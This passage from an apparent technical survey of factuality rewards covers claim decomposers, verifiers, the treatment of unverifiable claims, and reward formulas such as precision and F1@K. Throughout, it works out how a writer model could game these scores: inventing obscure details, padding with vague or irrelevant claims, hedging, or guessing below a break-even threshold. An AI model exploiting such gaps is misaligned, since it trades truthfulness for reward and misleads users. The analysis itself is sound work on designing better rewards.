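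DoveScore's formula also suits short summaries better than long reports. In a text with only two events, reversing them makes S_O zero, and the writer loses all credit for both. A report with 40 events has 780 pairs, so reversing two neighbouring events lowers S_O by about 0.1%, and the reward hardly changes even if those events are the cause and effect on which the report's main conclusion depends.

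## Statements that evidence cannot settle

Some statements can't get a clear verdict however well the decomposer splits them. Opinions, advice and forecasts like the following are unverifiable when the program computes the reward. No fact can show whether the Kelvane Bridge is beautiful or whether a visitor should see it at sunset, and a forecast that the bridge will close by 2035 can't be settled yet. The claim that Ingrid Moe later ran the city planning office is verifiable, since staff records could show that it is false, but it stays unsettled because the checker finds no source that mentions it.

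Researchers use different words for these two situations. In VeriScore, "unverifiable" describes content such as opinions and advice, which the decomposer leaves out. In the judge prompt of *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), a framework for evaluating scientific agents, it describes any claim that the evidence doesn't address. The claim about Moe's job, which VeriScore treats as verifiable, would be labeled "unverifiable" there. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "undecidable" for ambiguous and partly correct claims as well as claims that a web search can't confirm. A high rate of "unverifiable" claims may therefore mean that a text contains many opinions or that the search found too little.

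### Three treatments and what they reward

The Kelvane Bridge passage contains six atomic statements, one each about the opening date, the designer, Moe's later job, the cost, the residents' opinion and the forecast. Sources support three of them and contradict none.

| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| Count every statement without support as a failure | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Remove the opinion and the forecast, then count the rest the same way | 3/4 = 0.75 |
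| Penalize only contradictions | 6/6 = 1.00 |

The arithmetic suggests what each treatment would encourage a writer to do. These are predictions, not results from training. If a report has T counted statements and a score of P, adding a statement that earns credit w changes the score to

(PT + w) / (T + 1)

This is higher than P only if w is larger than P.

If every statement counts toward the score, opinions and forecasts earn zero, so each one lowers it. Deleting the last two sentences of the passage would raise its score from 0.50 to 0.75. A model trained on this score will therefore probably learn to avoid analysis, recommendations and hedging, even when the user has asked which of two policies is better.

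Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found a similar effect when they evaluated finished answers using a measure of precision that gives undecidable claims no credit. On the hardest prompts, Llama 3.1 405B scored 68.6%, while the smaller 70B version scored 70.1%. The larger model had a smaller share of claims labelled unsupported, but it scored lower because more of its claims were undecidable. The researchers read the 30 cases with the largest gaps and found that the larger model used more adjectives such as "solid" and "well-known". For example, it called a book a "solid foundation" for learning the Debian operating system, and the verifier marked this claim as undecidable. The verifier accepted the smaller model's description of the same book as a guide to Debian basics. Losing the word "solid" would hardly matter, but a reward based on this measure would also discourage judgements that readers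 need.

If a rule counts unverifiable claims as failures, the safest choice is to say nothing. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) filters finished answers rather than training the model that writes them. It labels claims as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and counts only supported claims as successes. The system then removes claims that score poorly on similarity to the question and the retrieved documents. When set to make 95% of answers fully supported, it kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, depending on the model and dataset, and left between about half and 90% of the answers empty. Empty answers count as fully supported. Much of this loss may come from the similarity score, which is a crude guide to whether a claim is supported.

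**Removing unverifiable statements before scoring**, as VeriScore does, means that neither opinions nor vague text can lower the score. If the writer replaces the statement about Moe's job with "Moe went on to have a distinguished career", the decomposer will probably extract nothing from it, and the score rises from 3/4 to 3/3. Adding recall doesn't prevent this, because recall depends only on the number of supported claims. With K = 4, F1@K rises from 0.75 to 0.86. In this case the change removes a false statement, as the reward is meant to encourage. But the writer would gain just as much by removing a true detail that the search couldn't confirm, and could add any amount of vague text without lowering the score.

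**Penalizing only contradictions** gives full credit to a statement that no source discusses. If a source contradicted one of the six statements, the score would be 5/6, or 0.83. Adding six invented details about Moe's childhood would raise it to 11/12, or 0.92, as long as no source covered her childhood. The writer would probably learn to make specific statements about obscure matters. The all-or-nothing training reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* prevents invented details from offsetting a contradiction, but it still doesn't penalize them.

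Writers can also benefit from being vague under this treatment. A labelling prompt in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes the rule "Wrong-but-vague is NOT a hallucination." A vague wrong answer still counts as incorrect, but it counts as a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference answer or includes a specific false detail. This rule sensibly separates invention from ignorance, but if a reward used no other rule, a writer could avoid penalties by never giving a name or a number.

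### Partial credit and exclusion

Removing opinions still leaves many unsettled claims. Song and colleagues had human annotators judge 320 claims that had already passed VeriScore's filter for verifiable content. The evidence supported 176 of them and contradicted 9. It left 135 unsettled, nearly always because it didn't address some part of the claim. Conflicting search results were the reason in only seven cases.

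The next table applies four possible treatments of unsettled claims to this sample, and to the four verifiable claims about the Kelvane Bridge.

| Credit for an unsettled claim | Kelvane Bridge | Song and colleagues' sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Half | 3.5/4 = 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Left out of the count | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Full | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0.97 |

The same verdicts give a precision of 55% or 97%, depending on whether claims that the evidence cannot settle are counted as wrong or correct. Counting them as correct also leaves little room to distinguish good reports from bad ones, because the scores then depend almost entirely on the 3% of claims that the evidence contradicted.

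Fatahi Bayat and colleagues chose half credit after checking what undecidable claims were really like. Two annotators examined 570 of them from 100 responses and found that 57% were factual and 43% were not. The researchers therefore gave each undecidable claim half the weight of an unsupported one in their hallucination score:

H = (unsupported claims + 0.5 × undecidable claims) / √(verifiable claims)

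Half credit for undecidable claims is reasonable on average, but it was less fair to some models than to others. For GPT-4o, 68% of undecidable claims were factual, compared with 51% for Llama 3.1 405B, so a fixed weight penalizes the more reliable model more. The share that is factual could also change during training. If a precision reward gave half credit, adding an invented detail that no source discusses would raise the score of any report below 0.5. This would reward weak models for inventing more, and fewer of their undecidable claims would be true.

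Song and colleagues had much less success settling such claims. They took 15 that their annotators had marked as inconclusive, read the full web pages behind the search results and then searched further. They confirmed one claim, that Google's Angular programming framework supports a technique called dependency injection, and found weak evidence against another, about chemical reactions in batteries. Two were too vague to check, and the other 11 remained unsettled. The difference from the FactBench result may be due to how the claims were selected. People had already failed to settle Song and colleagues' claims from the search results, whereas a language model had picked out FactBench's undecidable claims and may have included some that a person could settle easily.

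Leaving unsettled claims out avoids guessing how many are true. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this for a training reward in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. They sample eight answers to each question from the untrained model and check the claims against Wikipedia. They then remove duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims, and the rest become a checklist for that question. One part of the reward is the share of checklist facts that the writer's answer gets right, counting only the facts it addresses. An invented detail about something else doesn't change that share. This makes exclusion safer than giving unsettled claims full credit, because invented details would then count as correct and raise the share despite the answer's errors.

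But just excluding unsettled claims would leave most of an unusual answer unchecked. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate model to estimate, without searching, whether each claim in the answer is true. They train it only on claims that Wikipedia supported or contradicted, but during reinforcement learning it also has to score claims that Wikipedia couldn't have settled, which are unlike its training examples. The reward still depends on a guess about these claims, which the scoring model now makes. An attribution reward needs a similar rule for factual statements without a citation.

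### How much of a text is verifiable

The treatment of opinions matters more for some kinds of writing than for others. Song and colleagues ran VeriScore's decomposer on GPT-4's responses to 200 prompts of each kind.

| Kind of writing | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.03 |
| Answers to prompts that users had shared from ChatGPT | 0.92 |
| Answers to short factual questions | 1.00 |
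| Explanations for laypeople (the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five") | 1.71 |
| Answers to history questions (the Reddit forum AskHistorians) | 1.90 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Answers to LongFact questions | 2.24 |
| Continuations of non-fiction books | 2.31 |

A rule that penalizes all unsupported statements may work well enough for biographies, but it would also penalize the advice and explanations in an ordinary ChatGPT answer. But the figures don't show what share of each text is verifiable, because one sentence with many claims can offset several with none. They also depend on VeriScore's decomposer, which missed about a third of the factual sentences in Microsoft Copilot's answers.

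Human labels give a more direct estimate for those Copilot answers, which, like research reports, draw on web searches. Metropolitansky and Larson found that 63% of the sentences contained a factual claim. The rest included advice, speculation, interpretation and introductions to lists. Even people found the boundary hard to draw. The annotators' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.44 in the first practice round, and reached the final 0.72 only after discussion and a second round of practice. If a decomposer applies a different boundary from one report to the next, the writer gains or loses reward for no good reason.

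SAFE has a relevance check instead of a filter for verifiable content. Wei and colleagues justified it with an example in which a model answering a question about the Eiffel Tower adds that the Nile is in Egypt. Song and colleagues object that they never saw models add irrelevant facts like this, and that the check discards useful claims. They ran SAFE on five texts, and the check removed 11% of 211 claims. Of the removed claims, 58% were relevant. The rest were tautologies, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", or not claims at all.

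These percentages amount to about 13 relevant claims, or 6% of the total, from only five texts. Some of the judgements are also debatable. In Song and colleagues' example, someone asks what the insides of the most beautiful castles looked like, and SAFE removes the dates when builders worked on a castle in Sicily. The castle is relevant, but the dates don't describe its interior. The objection still matters for training, because a removed claim earns no credit if it is true and no penalty if it is false. But the good behaviour of untrained models doesn't show that a relevance check is unnecessary, because training that rewards each supported claim can encourage off-topic claims.

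### Hedges, attributed opinions and inferences

A filter for verifiable content works best on sentences that are clearly fact or clearly opinion, but much of the analysis in a research report is not clearly either one.

**Hedged claims.** Suppose the passage said that Moe "may have run" the city planning office. A decomposer could drop the sentence as speculation, for a score of 3/3. It could ignore the hedge and extract the claim that she ran the office, for a score of 3/4. Or the verifier could take the hedge literally and accept the claim because nothing rules it out, for a score of 4/4. None of these scores reflects whether the hedge fits the strength of the evidence, which readers need to know.

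Claimify usually drops hedged content. It discarded a sentence saying that a medical development "could revolutionize transplantation", and it cut from another sentence the warning that certain organisms "may not survive much longer", keeping only the threats to them. This prevents the verifier from judging predictions, but it also lets a writer easily protect a doubtful statement by hedging it. A forecast is easier to check if the writer reports its source. For example, "The city council plans to replace the bridge by 2035" is a claim about a present plan, which a council document could confirm.

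Nobody can verify that the Kelvane Bridge is the finest crossing in the country, but a survey could show that many residents think so. This attributed opinion is therefore verifiable if the decomposer treats it as a claim about what residents think, but not if it treats it as a claim about the bridge. If the opinion stays in the count and no survey is found, the score is 3/5 (0.60) with only the forecast removed, instead of 3/4 (0.75) with both removed.

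Attribution also changes what the verifier checks. "A local historian says that Moe ran the planning office" is true if the historian said it, even if Moe never worked there. A writer could therefore earn credit for a false statement by finding someone who has made it. Readers also may not know where an attribution ends. In one sentence, Copilot cites CNN for the view that solar power is among the best solutions to the climate crisis, then adds that it could dominate the US electricity grid in as little as ten years. Claimify rejected the whole sentence, partly because the forecast might have been Copilot's own.

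**Interpretations and conclusions.** In one example from Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines, a sentence says that two US states introduced incentives for renewable energy and that this highlights how much sustainability matters in policy. The guidelines treat the incentives as verifiable and the comment about sustainability as interpretation. Under the same guidelines, a broad conclusion drawn from the preceding sentences usually contains no verifiable claim. Such a conclusion may add little to a short answer, but it may be the main finding of a long report. A reward that scores only verifiable claims would not penalize a writer who got every detail right but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

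**Inferences from several sources.** Some conclusions are specific enough to check, but no single page states them. Song and colleagues cite a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation doesn't show that one strengthened the other. Similarly, checking the claim that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge would require evidence from many documents. VeriScore extracts such claims, but its verifier receives only search snippets, so it is likely to mark the claims as unsupported.

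Song and colleagues examined 40 supported and 40 unsupported claims from GPT-4o's explanations and book continuations to see which claims fail in this way. The supported ones read like encyclopedia entries, and snippets often confirmed them almost word for word. The unsupported ones had no direct evidence against them, but the snippets often didn't mention part of the claim or didn't connect its parts. Combining sources is a large part of what people want from a research report, but a reward based on snippets favors repeating what one page already says.

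### Evidence that is missing or misread

The sources a checker searches also determine how many true claims remain unsettled. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) measured this with biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by versions of it trained to be more factual. The study checked the same claims with the same verifier, first using VeriScore's web search and then using each person's Wikipedia article.

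Switching from the web to Wikipedia cut precision by about twenty points for the models that wrote full-length answers. The untrained model fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Nearly every claim that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web, but Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. The switch also moved two trained models from below the untrained one to above it. This change in ranking matters more for training than the lower scores do. If one report in a training group relies on facts from Wikipedia and another on equally true facts from local newspapers, the choice of evidence source can determine which report training makes more likely.

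Amatya and colleagues also checked VeriScore's verdicts. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted and half rejected, using up to ten web results for each claim. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

VeriScore was right to reject claims that the annotators couldn't settle from the search results, because those counted as unsupported. In the other 35% of rejections, both annotators thought the results supported the claim, so the verifier had misjudged evidence it already had. These percentages don't include the additional loss of true claims for which the search found nothing.

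Applying the two rates to the untrained model's biographies gives a rough idea of the effect on a reward. Out of 100 claims, VeriScore accepts about 35, 34 of them correctly, and rejects the other 65, although the search results support about 23 of those. The measured precision is 0.35, while the share of claims with support is about 0.57. VeriScore therefore rejects around two in five of the claims supported by its own search results. The true fraction could be quite different, because the sample was balanced between verdicts and the percentages exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed.

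A uniform drop in scores would do little harm, but wrong rejections also vary by chance from report to report. If two completely accurate reports each contain 25 claims, and each claim has a 20% chance of rejection, their measured precision would typically differ by about 0.09. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify that gap. These random differences should mostly cancel out over many questions, but they slow learning.

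Wrongful rejections don't cancel out when their rate depends on the kind of claim. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims that a single page states directly and 40% of true claims that require several sources. A report with 20 true claims of the first kind has an expected score of 0.95. If half of them are replaced with true conclusions from several sources, the expected score falls to 0.78. Training would consistently favor the first report and teach the writer to avoid conclusions that require several sources.

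## Errors made by the decomposer

Even when a verifier judges a claim correctly, the reward can be wrong, because the decomposer may have written a claim that the report doesn't make. The next table shows seven decomposer errors applied to the Kelvane Bridge passage. A faithful decomposition of the passage has four verifiable claims, and evidence supports all but the one about Ingrid Moe's later job, so the correct score is 3/4, or 0.75.

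| Error | What the decomposer does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | Adds that the bridge is made of steel, which the passage doesn't mention | 4/5 = 0.80 if evidence supports it, 3/5 = 0.60 if not |
| Changed meaning | Turns "may be replaced by 2035" into "will be replaced by 2035" | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Silent correction | Replaces Moe's false job with one she really held | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Omission | Skips the false job, or skips the true cost | 3/3 = 1.00, or 2/3 = 0.67 |
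| Over-splitting | Adds that the Kelvane Bridge is a bridge and that Moe was a designer, or makes three claims out of the false job | 5/6 = 0.83, or 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Under-splitting | Keeps the second sentence whole | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Duplication | Lists the opening date twice, or lists the false job twice | 4/5 = 0.80, or 3/5 = 0.60 |

Most of these errors can move the score in either direction. Under-splitting usually lowers it, but raises it when two false claims are merged into one. Silent correction only raises it, because it replaces false claims with true ones. Lost context, a further error discussed earlier, mostly lowers the score.

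When a decomposer changes the meaning of a claim, the cause is often a single word. Dropping "may" makes a claim stronger and harder to support, while dropping "only" makes it weaker. If a report says that a bridge is the only crossing on its river when there are two, a decomposer that extracts "the bridge is a crossing on the river" turns a false claim into a true one.

### What goes wrong in practice

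*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu et al.) examines cases in which the verifier was right about a whole text but wrong after the text was split, and sorts the causes into omission, ambiguity, over-splitting and changed meaning.

One text said that other countries had proved the US Food and Drug Administration wrong to withdraw its approval of hydroxychloroquine as a COVID drug. The decomposer returned three claims: other countries have proved something, the agency withdrew its approval, and hydroxychloroquine was considered a COVID drug. All three are easy to support, but the decomposer omitted the assertion that needed checking. Another text said that France had cancelled visas and deported people because a Pakistani politician had criticized its president. The decomposer kept the cancellations and deportations but left out the reason.

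Over-splitting can also produce claims unrelated to the subject. A chatbot's answer about a Russian fighter jet began with a disclaimer that, as an AI language model, it could not predict an aircraft's success. The decomposer split this disclaimer into four claims, including "I am an AI language model."

Hu and colleagues then had GPT-4o label the errors in a larger set of claim lists. FActScore's prompt produced far more over-splitting than VeriScore's, which more often left information out, as their designs would suggest. The labels are a rough guide, since they matched human judgement in 83 of 100 cases.

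### Copying implausible statements

Silent correction is especially damaging in a reward because it hides the errors that the reward should penalize. One text in the *Decomposition Dilemmas* study said that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal, two figures from Philippine history, founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The decomposer returned four claims, each stating that one of the men did *not* found one of the institutions. All four are true, so an entirely wrong text would score 4/4. *DecMetrics* warns of a subtler version, in which the decomposer replaces an actor's wrong birth date with the right one.

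Developers train language models to avoid stating falsehoods, so a decomposer may correct a report's errors when it should extract them unchanged. *Decomposed Entailment* (August 2026) therefore uses an extraction prompt with an instruction to copy implausible statements verbatim. Statements that conflict with what the model learned in training are the ones it is most likely to correct, and also the ones most likely to be wrong. Without such an instruction, a writer would probably be penalized less for getting a famous date wrong than for getting an obscure one wrong, because the decomposer would be more likely to correct the famous date.

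A sentence copied verbatim keeps its pronouns and vague references, so a decomposer must change some words to make each claim understandable on its own. The prompt has to distinguish replacing a pronoun with a name from correcting a factual error.

The same prompt also caps the number of claims, which makes the amount of checking predictable but leaves the content beyond the cap unchecked. With a cap of 20, for example, at least 180 of the claims in a 200-claim report would have no effect on the reward. If the decomposer works from the top of the report, errors near the end don't lower the writer's reward. If it selects claims by importance, the selection may vary from one run to the next.

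### Entailment and coverage

Researchers usually measure a decomposer by entailment, the share of its claims that follow from the text, and by coverage, the share of the text's checkable content that the claims capture. Both are needed because entailment catches only claims that go beyond the text, such as inventions, most silent corrections and "will" in place of "may". A claim that drops "only" from the text still follows from it and passes, as do duplicates, trivial claims and the three empty claims about hydroxychloroquine.

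Metropolitansky and Larson first measured entailment with a small entailment model, but it disagreed with their own labels on 32 of 80 claims in one configuration and 12 of 80 in another. They then switched to GPT-4o, whose verdicts showed no statistically significant difference between VeriScore and Claimify. VeriScore's entailment rate of 99.2% is slightly higher than the 96% to 97% that two model judges gave it on long answers in the TriQua study.

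They measured coverage within each sentence. For example, from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes," one decomposer might extract the claims that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes, while another extracts the two numbers. Both find claims in the sentence, but only the second captures what can be checked. They therefore had GPT-4o divide each sentence into pieces of information, called elements, label each element as verifiable or unverifiable, and judge whether the extracted claims covered it. The table gives percentages for the Microsoft Copilot answers used in their earlier comparison.

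| | Claimify | DnD | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable elements covered | 87.6 | 92.2 | 87.4 | 56.1 |
| Unverifiable elements left out or only implied | 88.8 | 19.5 | 26.2 | 96.9 |
| Elements handled correctly | 87.9 | 76.9 | 74.6 | 64.7 |
| Claims that the text entails | 99.0 | 89.1 | 96.6 | 99.2 |

VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful, but they missed 44% of the verifiable elements. It skipped only about a third of the sentences, so it probably also drops details from the ones it uses. SAFE extracted 61 claims per answer but still missed about an eighth of the verifiable elements.

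GPT-4o extracted the claims, listed the elements and judged the coverage, so any systematic errors it makes could affect all three steps. The comparison also left out the 19% of sentences for which GPT-4o's labels conflicted with the human annotators'. But when Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 80 sentences by hand, they agreed with 97% of the coverage labels. Claimify's lead over SAFE and DnD comes mainly from leaving out unverifiable content, which is an explicit aim only in Claimify's prompt.

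The evaluation deliberately does not measure how finely each system splits claims, because splitting has no natural end. "California has banned plastic bags" could be reduced to "California has implemented a ban", and even to "California exists".

### Counting faithful claims

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) defined an earlier measure, DecompScore, as the average number of claims per passage that the original sentences support. Because the score is a count rather than a percentage, a decomposer can raise it by being more faithful or by splitting the text into more claims.

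In the test, every decomposition method split the same set of biographies, which covered 500 people and were written by each of 12 language models. A small Llama model then judged the claims, first against the source sentence for DecompScore and then against Wikipedia for FActScore.

| Method | Claims per biography | DecompScore | Claims the sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell-inspired examples | 43.5 | 42.3 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
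| FActScore's examples, different instruction | 32.9 | 32.1 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| PredPatt (grammatical parser) | 33.2 | 29.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 27.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 20.0 | 98.1% | 33.0% |

The same biographies had an average FActScore of 24.1% when PredPatt was used to split them into claims, and between 33.0% and 35.3% with the other methods. PredPatt derives claims from a sentence's grammar, and a language model then rewrites them as full sentences. This process turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and a mention of two university degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

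A bad decomposer can also change which model scores highest. GPT-4's biographies had the highest FActScore of the 12 models with every prompt-based method, but with PredPatt they came third, behind those of ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. PredPatt produced about 64 claims from the average GPT-4 biography, and the biographies' own sentences supported only 83% of them, compared with 94% for Alpaca 65B. PredPatt's mistakes therefore lowered the scores of GPT-4's longer biographies more.

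The team's own method had the highest DecompScore. The examples in its prompt follow Bertrand Russell's idea that an atomic fact gives one property of a thing or one relation between things. The examples seem to matter more than the instruction, because two prompts with the same examples and different instructions scored almost the same, while changing the examples added about ten claims per biography.

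Wanner and colleagues argue that the best decomposition gives the most reliable estimate of a text's factual precision, and they judge quality largely by DecompScore. Their argument assumes that smaller claims are better, which the experiments on granularity don't support. The WiCE prompt produced the most faithful claims but had the lowest DecompScore because it split the text less. *DecMetrics*, which calls the measure ClaimScore, adds that a decomposer could score very highly by repeatedly paraphrasing the same claims.

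### Penalizing repetition

*DecMetrics* proposes three scores that are meant to balance one another. Correctness is the share of claims that the original text entails. Completeness is the probability, according to a trained model, that the claims together cover the original. The third, semantic entropy, measures variety. A model groups claims that overlap in meaning, and if P(C) is the share of claims in group C, then

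semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

Four distinct claims have an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms), while four claims that form two pairs of paraphrases have 0.69. The score therefore falls when a decomposer repeats claims, but it rises with the number of distinct claims, even if they are trivial or wrong. In the study's tests, Llama 3.2 3B had by far the highest entropy, 2.62, although the text entailed only 10.8% of its claims.

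The sum of the three scores served as the reward for training a small decomposer. Reinforcement learning barely changed the model's correctness, which went from 98.94% to 98.96%, and left its completeness at 93.70%, but raised entropy from 0.25 to 0.28.

The scoring models may also miss the errors that matter most, such as a dropped "may" or "only". The incorrect claims in their training data came from other parts of the same Wikipedia summaries, which makes them easier to spot. The scoring model was 99.1% accurate on test data of this kind but 72.0% accurate on MultiNLI, a general test of whether one sentence follows from another. Three of the four existing models in the comparison exceeded 92% on MultiNLI.

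*FactLens* (2024) is a benchmark for evaluating this kind of splitting, with hand-curated data and automatic evaluators of claim quality. It reports that the evaluators' ratings align with human judgement.

### Repairing the list

The simplest repair, which Wanner and colleagues recommend, is to delete every claim that the source sentence doesn't support, so that the writer isn't penalized for claims the decomposer invented. Filtering raised or preserved FActScore in 80 of 84 combinations of writer and method. With FActScore's own prompt, the average rose from 35.3% to 38.0%, although the filter removed only about one claim in 35. Removing so few claims evenly across the biographies would have raised the average by about one point at most, so the rest of the rise probably comes from a small number of texts, such as the refusals to answer in the dataset. Filtering can't restore information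 that the decomposer left out.

Hu and colleagues had a language model review each list of claims. Given definitions of the error types, the model either explained what was wrong and wrote a better list or decided that the text didn't need splitting. When GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, this raised balanced accuracy with FActScore's prompt from 57.9% to 67.0% on FELM's short answers and from 49.9% to 56.7% on BingChat's longer ones. VeriScore's prompt gained only one point on each. After the review, both prompts did slightly better than no splitting. Much of the gain for FActScore's prompt may come from undoing its over-splitting, since the reviewer could merge claims or leave the text whole.

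*CREDENCE*, from June 2026, relies on fixed rules as far as possible. After a language model has split a sentence, a program runs three checks:

- It analyses each claim's grammar to see whether the claim still contains more than one statement.
- It looks for names, dates and numbers in the original sentence that appear in none of the claims.
- It compares the claims' embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, and flags pairs with a similarity of at least 0.92 as duplicates.

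The program then splits compound claims, adds missing names or numbers to the closest claim, and deletes duplicates. If problems remain, it prompts the language model to repair the list, but only once.

On 100 sentences in the style of social media posts, the rules cut the share of compound claims from 13.8% to 5.7% for Phi-3-mini, from 8.7% to 4.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 3.6% to zero for Gemma 3 12B. These figures overstate the method's benefit because the test set and the repair rules use the same logic for splitting at conjunctions, as the paper acknowledges. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no compound claims, and applying the rules to its lists risked breaking up good claims. The system therefore leaves a list unchanged if it passes all three checks.

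Asking a model to repair its own list of claims is riskier than applying rules. About 4% of repair requests increased the share of compound claims. In the paper's example, a model given the correct claim "The bridge collapsed" adds that the road was blocked, which makes the claim compound and introduces an invented detail.

None of the three checks tests whether the text entails a claim, so a claim that changes "may be replaced" to "will be replaced" would pass. The rules can even cause an omission. In one of the paper's examples, the original sentence states that a website went offline because a database crashed at 09:18. The approved split has one claim about the crash and one about the website. Both are atomic and the time is preserved, but the split omits that the crash took the website down.

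### Random and systematic errors

Even a good decomposer can return different lists of claims for the same response. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, the two lists were identical for fewer than half of them. Some differences may be harmless rewording, but others change the number of claims and therefore the score.

An attempt to reproduce the results of *FactAlign* gives some idea of how much scores vary between runs. The researchers evaluated one model twice with SAFE on 64 prompts, and its average score differed by 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 5.0. The width of that interval implies that the differences on individual prompts had a standard deviation of roughly 14 points. Claim extraction is only one possible source of this variation, along with the searches and the verdicts.

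Random errors of this kind add noise to the comparison between sampled reports, but they don't consistently favor any way of writing. If one report is truly 0.03 better than another, and each score varies across repeated extractions with a standard deviation of 0.03, the worse report will score higher about 24% of the time. Extracting the claims four times and averaging the scores cuts this to about 8%, but takes four times the extraction compute.

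Systematic errors recur whenever a text has a certain feature, so averaging doesn't remove them. Amatya and colleagues found several in the claims VeriScore extracted. From a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore extracted bare song titles such as "Come to Jesus" and counted them as supported claims. From another, it extracted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as separate claims and credited both. In an audit of 300 extracted claims, both annotators judged that 24 (8%) were not claims at all. The sample contained equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims and of relevant and irrelevant ones, so this figure doesn't estimate the overall rate.

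If a decomposer consistently counts titles as supported claims, adding a list of ten titles to a report with 15 of 20 claims supported raises its score from 0.75 to 0.83 (25/30). Reports with such lists will score above the rest of their training group, so training will make them more common. The same applies to any kind of sentence the decomposer regularly skips or corrects, since errors in those sentences carry no penalty.

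Developers can tell the decomposer's random errors from those that depend on writing style by writing the same facts in two styles, such as prose and a list, and running the decomposer several times on each version. Differences between runs on the same version are random error. If the versions' average scores still differ after many runs, the decomposer is treating the styles differently, and a model trained on those scores can learn to use the higher-scoring style.

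## How claim verdicts are combined into a factuality reward

After the verifier judges the claims, a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. This formula determines how sure a writer should be before adding another claim. Suppose a report has T claims, S of them supported, and the writer could add one more that the verifier would mark as supported with probability p. The claim is worth adding if it raises the expected reward, which for most formulas means p must exceed a break-even value.

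This probability depends on the checker as well as the facts. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore rejected about one in five of the claims that both annotators agreed its search results supported. So a claim that the writer knows to be true, and that the search results support, may have a p of only about 0.8. The value is probably lower in texts like the untrained model's biographies, where VeriScore rejected most claims.

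The Kelvane Bridge passage has S = 3 and T = 4 if we exclude its opinion and forecast. The examples below start from these numbers.

### Precision and its smoothed form

Adding the claim changes factual precision from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1) on average. As with the credit w in the earlier formula, this is an increase only if

p > S/T

Adding a claim raises precision on average only if the claim's chance of passing is higher than the report's current precision, which is 0.75 in the example. A writer whose report is 30% accurate can therefore gain by adding claims that will probably fail, as long as each has more than a 30% chance of passing, so rewarding precision encourages weak writers to keep guessing. If all of a report's claims have passed, another claim can't raise precision and lowers it on average if it has any chance of being rejected, which gives accurate writers a reason to stop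 adding claims.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues use S/(T + 1) instead, so that the program never divides by zero when a text has no claims. The expected score after the addition is (S + p)/(T + 2), which is higher than the current score when

p > S/(T + 1)

In the example, the break-even value falls to 0.6. Amatya and colleagues point out that this form also favors longer answers, because it equals precision multiplied by T/(T + 1). A text with every claim supported scores 0.5 with one claim, 0.91 with ten and 0.98 with fifty. The effect almost disappears in a long report. If 150 of 200 claims are supported, for example, the break-even value is 0.746 instead of 0.75.

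The full reward has two more terms:

S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × relevance

The logarithmic term rewards detail. Relevance is 1 if a language model prefers the response to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1 regardless of its claims. Chen and colleagues set μ to 0.1 and tried λ values of 0, 0.01 and 0.1. Their main model uses λ = 0, which removes the detail term.

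If the new claim passes, the logarithm grows by L = log((S + 2)/(S + 1)). The expected change in the first two terms is then

(p(T + 1) − S) / ((T + 1)(T + 2)) + pλL

which is positive when

p > S / ((T + 1)(1 + λL(T + 2)))

For the passage, L is 0.223 (using natural logarithms). A λ of 0.01 lowers the break-even value only from 0.6 to 0.592, while a λ of 0.1 lowers it to 0.529, or by about 12%. The same λ of 0.1 also lowers it by about 12% for a report with 30 of 40 claims supported. As a report grows, each further claim adds less to the logarithm but also affects precision less, and the two changes nearly cancel out.

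Extra claims can raise the reward by more than the relevance term can lower it. With λ = 0, adding 25 true but irrelevant claims to a report with 30 of 40 claims supported raises the first term from 0.732 to 0.833, slightly more than the 0.1 that the report could lose by becoming less relevant.

### F1@K and the choice of K

F1@K makes guessing much more attractive. As long as S is no higher than K, substituting P = S/T and R = S/K into the harmonic mean gives

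F1@K = 2S/(T + K)

One more claim raises the expected score when

p > S/(T + K)

The break-even value is half the current score, so it cannot exceed 0.5 while the report is short of its target. With K = 10, the break-even value for the passage is 3/14, or 0.214, so the writer gains on average from adding any claim with less than a 78.6% chance of failing.

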